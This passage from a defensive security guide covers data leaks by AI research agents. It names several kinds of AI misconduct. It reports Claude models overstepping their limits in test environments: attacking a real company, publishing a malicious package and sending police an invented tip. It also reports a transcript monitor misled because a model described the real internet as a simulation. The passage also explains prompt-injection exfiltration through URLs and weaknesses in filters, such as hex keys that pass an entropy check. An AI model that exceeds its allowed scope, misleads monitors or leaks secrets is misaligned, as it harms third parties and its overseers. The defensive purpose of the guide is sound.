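In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer showed no sign of the leak. A company would have had to check the agent's requests, as well as its answers, to detect these attacks.

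The researchers then compared defences, using 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Model tried to contact the attacker | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Rules against suspicious addresses and redirects | 83.3% | 0% |
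| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the most convincing, because the model tried to contact the attacker in every run and the allowlist blocked every attempt. But the attacker's domain was clearly not on the list, so the test didn't cover leaks through an approved site. Instructions to the model worked much less well, and the difference between 66.7% and 56.7% is only three runs.

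The test of the other filters may have been easy. The rules against suspicious addresses block any path that contains "collect", and the attack in the paper's example used that word, but an attacker could give the page another name.

The result for random-looking text is the weakest, because the model made no attempt, so the filter had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when a filter is active. Such avoidance would be hard to explain, because the filter acts only after the model has written the request.

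There is also a problem with the filter's threshold. It measures entropy, which is higher when a text uses many different characters about equally often:

```
H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)
```

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the text that consists of character *i*. The filter blocked values longer than ten characters with an entropy above 4.0 bits. A text with *k* different characters scores at most log₂(*k*), so a key written only in the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f, which has at most 16 different characters, can never exceed 4.0. The paper's fake example key scores 3.85, and the example company's harmless query about usual penalties scores 3.86. The filter would pass both, and any threshold low enough to block the key would also block the query. A wrapper should test each word separately and use a different rule for keys with few different characters.

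The 88% may be too low or too high for other agents. Lan and colleagues call it a lower bound because their hostile instructions were simple and undisguised. But they also made the attack easier by putting the key in the context window and giving the model almost no other instructions. They tested one small model and expect stronger models to be at least as vulnerable, because stronger models follow instructions better. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives some evidence against this. It reports that most attacks OpenAI knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But OpenAI doesn't publish a rate, and it describes one attack from 2025 that worked in half of the tests.

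### OpenAI's check on links

The allowlist worked in the Silent Egress test, but a research agent opens too many different sites for a short list to cover. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a check on the exact address instead of the site:

1. A crawler, which is a program that records public web pages, builds an index of addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
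2. When the agent wants to load an address, the system looks for exactly that address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads the page automatically.
4. If it isn't, the system tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user and asks before opening the page.

An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. Suppose the example agent asks for these two addresses:

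```
https://contract-tips.example/late-penalties
https://contract-tips.example/picture?text=4-percent-a-day
```

Suppose an agent requests two URLs on the same site. One is an ordinary article that a web crawler has probably seen. The other is a URL that a hostile page persuaded the agent to make up, so it won't be in the crawler's index. A list of trusted sites would treat the two requests alike.

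OpenAI rejects a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites have redirects, so a link can begin at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. It also says a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. The index check has a similar drawback for pages that are very new or that a site creates on request, because the crawler may not have recorded them.

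In March, OpenAI described the broader safeguard, called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. When it detects this, Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. OpenAI also applies it to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent. An index of public URLs can't show whether a search is safe, because most queries are new text. OpenAI doesn't report how many leaks Safe Url catches or how often it interrupts harmless work.

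OpenAI promises only to prevent unnoticed leaks through the address itself. A page in the index can still contain false information or hostile instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who reported such leaks to OpenAI in 2023, calls the check a significant improvement but notes that small amounts of information can still leak. The researcher suggests keeping a temporary copy of each page, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. An earlier version of the check was missing from OpenAI's apps for Mac and iPhone, so a company should test every product where it uses the agent.

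Other software may also open an address that the agent writes. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* warns that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram can load a preview of a link in an agent's reply before anyone clicks the link. The chat app makes that request, so a check on the agent's own page requests won't catch it. If the example company's staff talk to the agent through a chat app, they should turn link previews off.

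### Stored copies and addresses from the user

The example company can't index the public web, but its wrapper can enforce a simpler version of the same rule by letting the agent open an address only if that exact address appeared in the search results or in a message from the staff. The agent then can't open an address it made up with a secret in it. The wrapper should apply the rule again at every redirect.

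The company could also let the agent read only stored copies, as Codex's search tool does by default, or only pages whose addresses the staff supply. The methods compare like this:

| Method | Who receives the address | How private text could still leave in a request | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live page, if its exact address is in a public index | The site | A little, through the choice of pages | New pages and pages created on request |
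| Stored copy | The company that keeps the copies | In an address the agent makes up, which goes to that company | Recent changes to the page |
| Live page, only from an address the staff supply | The site | In a private link that someone pastes | Search results and links to other pages |

A stored copy of a page keeps the contract from the page's author only if the service never contacts the live site. If the service fetches a missing page on request, it sends the made-up address to the author.

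Addresses supplied by the staff are the safest choice for a job with a few known sources, such as comparing the contract with three published templates. They don't suit open-ended research, because the agent can't follow a promising link without asking. Embrace The Red reports that, besides addresses in the index, ChatGPT treats an address the user types as safe for that conversation. The staff should know this before they paste a link that contains a password or an access code.

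### What the list of visited pages reveals

Even when no address contains a secret, an observer can learn a lot from which sites the agent visits. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examined what an internet provider could infer from encrypted traffic. The agents in the study visited between 70 and 140 domains for each question, far more than a person usually would. From the domains and timing alone, a trained model recovered over 73% of what the question was about, by the researchers' own measure of similarity. The method still worked when the researchers hid 40% of the visits.

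The sites an agent visits may also learn about its user. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) shows that the agent's choice of pages can reveal private information about the user, and that existing defences largely miss this. It proposes fetching a set of pages that doesn't depend on the private information and choosing among them locally. For the contract, the agent could download general guides to penalties of every size and pick the relevant one on the company's own server.

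Jeong and colleagues tried limiting the range of sites and adding decoy questions, which reduced the attack's success by 29% on average. Fetching stored copies of pages from a single service would hide the individual sites from the internet provider, but that service would then have the complete list of sites.

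## Testing the controls and responding to a leak

A control that has stopped working usually causes no error. If someone leaves a direct route to the internet open, the agent searches and downloads as before, so the company discovers the fault either by testing for it or after a leak.

### Anthropic's open test environments

In 2026, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company, Irregular, left an internet connection open during tests of the hacking ability of Anthropic's models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular had built some of the environments. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

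Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports what a search of 141,006 test runs found. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 outside systems ran it. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

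Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. US congressman Greg Casar had sent Anthropic questions about the incidents. After Anthropic replied, Casar (2026) wrote back that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for roughly three months.

That figure was out of date by 9 September, when Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

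Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When that layer failed, no live monitor stopped the runs.

A simple connection test would probably have exposed the fault in the Opus 4.7 case, where the model's container had direct internet access. It might have missed Mythos 5's route out, which relied on credentials the model found during the exercise. A company also has to look for indirect routes like this.

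### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices. Besides cutting off the internet by default, the partner should:

1. Keep API keys outside the test environment.
2. Verify the configuration before every evaluation.
3. Have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
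4. Confirm that the task can be solved.
5. State in the prompt which systems and actions are in scope.
6. Run a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the run if the model leaves that scope.

Anthropic doesn't ask this of ordinary customers, whose models have more safeguards. But the example company can copy most of the list with little effort. It can run the escape test in a copy of the agent's container that holds only fake secrets.

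The January incident shows why the fourth item belongs in a list about security. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer finish the exercise. It tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. The model then looked for other ways to finish and broke into a stranger's machine. The example company should check that its agent can report failure and end a job.

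Telling a model which systems are in scope has a limited effect. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. This matters for overnight jobs, where an instruction given at the start will be hundreds of turns old by morning.

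### The test plan

A script can run the quick tests before every task and start the agent only if they all pass. The other tests need a person or interrupt the agent's work, so the company runs them after each change.

| Test | How to run it | Expected result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Ignore the proxy settings and try to reach the company's own outside test server, by name and by IP address | Every attempt fails, and the test server receives nothing | Before every task |
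| Unlisted site | Ask the proxy for a site that isn't on the allowlist | The proxy refuses and logs the request | Before every task |
| Canary in a query | Send the search wrapper a query that contains a fake token | The wrapper refuses it and raises an alert | Before every task |
| Permitted request | Read a file in a practice repository through the proxy | The request succeeds | Before every task |
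| Expired token | Use a token from the agent's server a few minutes after it expires | The code host refuses it | After each change |
| Another network | Use a valid token over a phone's mobile connection | The code host refuses it | After each change |
| Proxy failure | Stop the proxy during a harmless job | Requests fail, and the outside script ends the agent's session within ten seconds | After each change |
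| Stop command | End a running job from outside the container | The agent and every program it started stop | After each change |

A test can give the expected result for the wrong reason. If name lookups are disabled in the container, a direct connection to `test.example` fails even when the container can still reach the internet by IP address. The script should therefore also try the server's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. The permitted request guards against a similar mistake, because if the proxy has crashed, that request fails along with those to unlisted sites.

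For the same reason, the two token tests should each change only one thing. The employee tries the expired token from the permitted address, so only its age can explain the refusal. For the phone test, the employee needs a token that has just worked from the server.

The script has to run inside the agent's container and under the agent's account, because a test from an employee's laptop takes a different route. A failed check might look like this:

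```
09:00:01  direct connection by name      failed     as expected
09:00:02  direct connection by address   CONNECTED  agent not started
```

A "change" includes a new allowlist entry, an added tool, an update to the agent's software and a rebuilt machine. Suppliers also change their services without telling every customer, so the company should run the whole plan once a month even if its own staff have changed nothing.

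The daily canary test should use a fake token reserved for that purpose. The script can then confirm the alert's arrival without waking anyone, and staff won't learn to ignore canary alerts.

### Planting canaries

Canaries also work between tests. A fake credential has no legitimate use, so an alert about one is rarely a false alarm. The company can discover a leak when a scanner finds the credential in outgoing traffic or when somebody tries to use it. To detect attempted use, the company can create a real account with no permissions and have the service report every login attempt. This also catches leaks that bypassed the proxy.

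A canary credential has to look real, because an attacker who knows how a company makes its fakes may recognise them by their length or prefix. For each kind of credential, Chauhan and Revankar counted how often one character follows another in real examples, added random noise so that no single example had much influence, and generated fakes from those counts. They put the fakes in the text the model reads and kept the real credentials in a separate store that only the tools use.

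They also give a formula for the chance of catching a thief who takes one credential at random:

```
P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)
```

Here *m* is the number of real credentials the agent can see, *k* is the number of canaries, and *β* is the chance that the scanner misses a leaked canary. With two real credentials, eight canaries and a *β* of 1%, the chance is about 79%. With two canaries, it falls to about 50%. If a nearby label shows which credential is real, the thief can take that one, and the formula no longer applies.

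The example company is in a better position because its injecting proxy keeps real credentials away from the agent, so *m* is zero and every placeholder is also a canary.

The measured results vary enormously with the attack:

| Test | Canary check alone | Better result in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| One leaked canary, in a small set of scenarios | 99% | None reported |
| Single-turn attacks from published collections | 30% | 94% for the full system, which also reads the model's internal calculations |
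| Slow leaks over 20 turns, in 50 invented conversations | 6% | 90% with a running total of estimated leakage |

The 99% figure measures only how often the detector catches a leaked canary. The method can catch only text that resembles a canary, so some attacks in the second test probably either never touched one or disguised it first. In the slow attacks, the agent leaked a little at a time, and no single reply contained enough to match. Chauhan and Revankar built the small set of conversations themselves and call these results preliminary.

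Their study excludes dishonest model companies, compromised software and leaks through hidden side channels. It also excludes credentials in the structured arguments that an agent passes to its tools, such as search queries, so these percentages don't measure how well a wrapper would catch a canary in a query. Chauhan and Revankar call this gap severe and recommend checking the arguments before the agent's program sends them, as the search wrapper does.

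The study covers only credentials, but the company can also plant fake private text. A decoy contract with an invented customer and an unusual penalty rate, such as 3.7%, gives the wrapper an exact phrase to search for. Staff need to know which contract is the decoy.

The alert also has to depend on where the canary is sent. Roleke, a blogger, planted realistic fake secrets in six software projects and logged everything that coding agents sent to their model companies. When he asked the agents to look around the code and help set it up, every agent sent at least one fake secret from each project on every run. The test was informal, but the result is unsurprising. The example company should therefore log canaries sent to the model company and raise an alarm if one goes anywhere else.

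### Watching what the agent does

A canary only detects an agent that touches it, so a person or a monitor also has to watch the agent's other actions. After the first three incidents, Anthropic tested several of its monitors on them. The check in Claude Code's auto mode, which can block an action before it happens, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the third model's.

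A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards did worst on the most serious incident. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The example company should therefore base its alarms on what the proxy and the wrapper record, and use the agent's explanation as background.

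Even a task that looks harmless can go wrong without anyone noticing. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a Claude model that, on 18 July, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. Its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. The police department, which had filtered the tip out as spam, says Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. A proxy that allowed only read-only HTTP methods would have blocked most web form submissions, and its log would have shown the attempt the same day.

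Someone has to read that log. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. A company should be able to name who collects and who reviews its own agent's network logs.

### The order of response

When an alert turns out to be real, the company should:

1. Stop the agent.
2. Revoke the leaked credential and anything derived from it.
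3. Read the proxy's log and the logs of the services involved.
4. Close the route the secret took.
5. Ask the recipient to delete the data.
6. Notify the people affected.

The employee should stop the agent first, because a running agent can leak more or fetch a new token just after someone revokes the old one. The employee should do this from outside the container and not ask the model to stop itself. A second person, if available, can revoke the credential at the same time. They should keep the container's files and logs as evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that METR wiped a laptop during its response. A company that does the same should first copy what it needs from the machine.

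Revoking one token may not be enough, because a thief may have used it to create another token or to add a login key, as METR's attacker did on the researcher's server. The repository may also contain passwords the thief could read. If a service can't revoke a token, an administrator can remove the permissions it relies on. According to GitGuardian, Hugging Face first replaced the credentials it knew were affected and then began replacing others as a precaution. This order also makes sense for a small company, because the known leaks are more urgent.

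The employee should first list every place that holds relevant logs, because Anthropic missed its January incident by searching an incomplete set of logs. The proxy's log shows where the request went and how much data it contained. The employee should search it for earlier requests to the same place, since the one that raised the alert may not have been the first. The code host's log shows whether anyone used the token and from which address.

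Hugging Face had so much material to read, including decoys the attackers had left, that it used an AI agent to reconstruct the events. The agent ran on GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download. A company that runs such a model on its own machines avoids sending the leaked secrets to another outside party.

The logs should show which route to close, such as an allowlist entry that is too broad or a tool that runs outside the container. The agent stays off until the whole test plan passes again.

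### Asking the recipient to delete the data

The company should promptly ask the search provider to delete the query, but plan as if it won't be deleted. The provider may have no duty to delete a single query on request, and the company should assume it has none unless the contract says otherwise. The provider may also be unable to find the query if, like Brave, it can't link queries to people.

A provider that agrees to delete a query may already have copied it to a backup or let it reach others, as happened with the ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console. The customer can't check a provider's claim that every copy is gone, and anyone who read the query before it was deleted may still know what it said.

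The company should therefore tell the retail chain about the leaked clause without waiting for the provider's reply.

### Telling those affected

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified its partner and the affected organisations the following Monday. Reporting quickly has a drawback, because early accounts are often wrong. In its July report, Anthropic described three incidents and said they were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. In September it added a fourth and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models had believed.

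The example company's first notice should therefore separate what the staff found in the logs from what they suspect, and promise a correction if any of it turns out to be wrong. Deadlines for such notices vary by contract and law, so the company should look up its own before a leak happens and keep them with the customer's contact details.

### A timed drill

Suppose the example agent sends the repository token and the contract's penalty clause to the search service in a single query. The staff can rehearse this with a token for an empty practice repository and an invented clause, using their own test server in place of the search service. They set the wrapper to raise an alert without blocking, so that the request actually leaves. The record might read:

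```
09:40  code host issues the token, valid for one hour
10:00  the query leaves with the token and the clause
10:04  an employee sees the alert
10:05  the employee stops the agent
10:08  the employee revokes the token and confirms that it fails
10:25  the logs show one request to one destination
10:50  the wrapper blocks again, and every test passes
11:00  the employee sends the deletion request
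11:30  the notice to the retail chain is ready
```

The exposure of a real token and clause depends on these assumptions:

- The agent holds the real token, as it would if a tool couldn't work with a placeholder.
- With the controls, the token expires at 10:40 and works only from the company's address.
- Without them, it never expires and works from anywhere, and nobody notices the leak for 21 days, as in the METR theft.
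- Once an alert or a discovery comes, revocation takes eight minutes and works at once.
- The search service keeps queries for 90 days, as Brave does by default.

| Situation | How long an outsider could use the token | How long the clause stays in the search log |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 21 days and 8 minutes, from anywhere | 90 days |
| Controls on, wrapper alerts but doesn't block | 8 minutes, only from the company's address | 90 days |
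| Controls on, wrapper misses the query | 40 minutes, only from the company's address | 90 days |
| Controls on, wrapper blocks the query | No time | No time |

The token's exposure falls from 30,248 minutes to 8, or to 40 if nobody notices the leak. How much that helps depends on how soon a thief tries to use the token. If the average delay is three days, as it might be for a token leaked in a log that few people read, the chance of an attempt falls from over 99% to 0.9%, even with 40 minutes of exposure. If the average delay is two minutes, the chance of an attempt within eight minutes is still 98%, and the source restriction has to stop the thief.

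The first three rows are the same for the clause. It stays exposed for at least 90 days, and longer if someone copied it from the log. Zero-retention terms would cut its time in the log to almost nothing if the service honored them. Otherwise, only the wrapper makes a difference, by blocking the query before it leaves.

The eight minutes is a guess until somebody runs a drill. At the example company, only the lead developer could originally revoke the repository token, so the first drill should take place on a day when that person is away. Another should start at two in the morning. If nobody sees the alert until eight, a permanent token stays usable for more than six hours, while the one-hour token in this example expires at 02:40 without anyone having to act.
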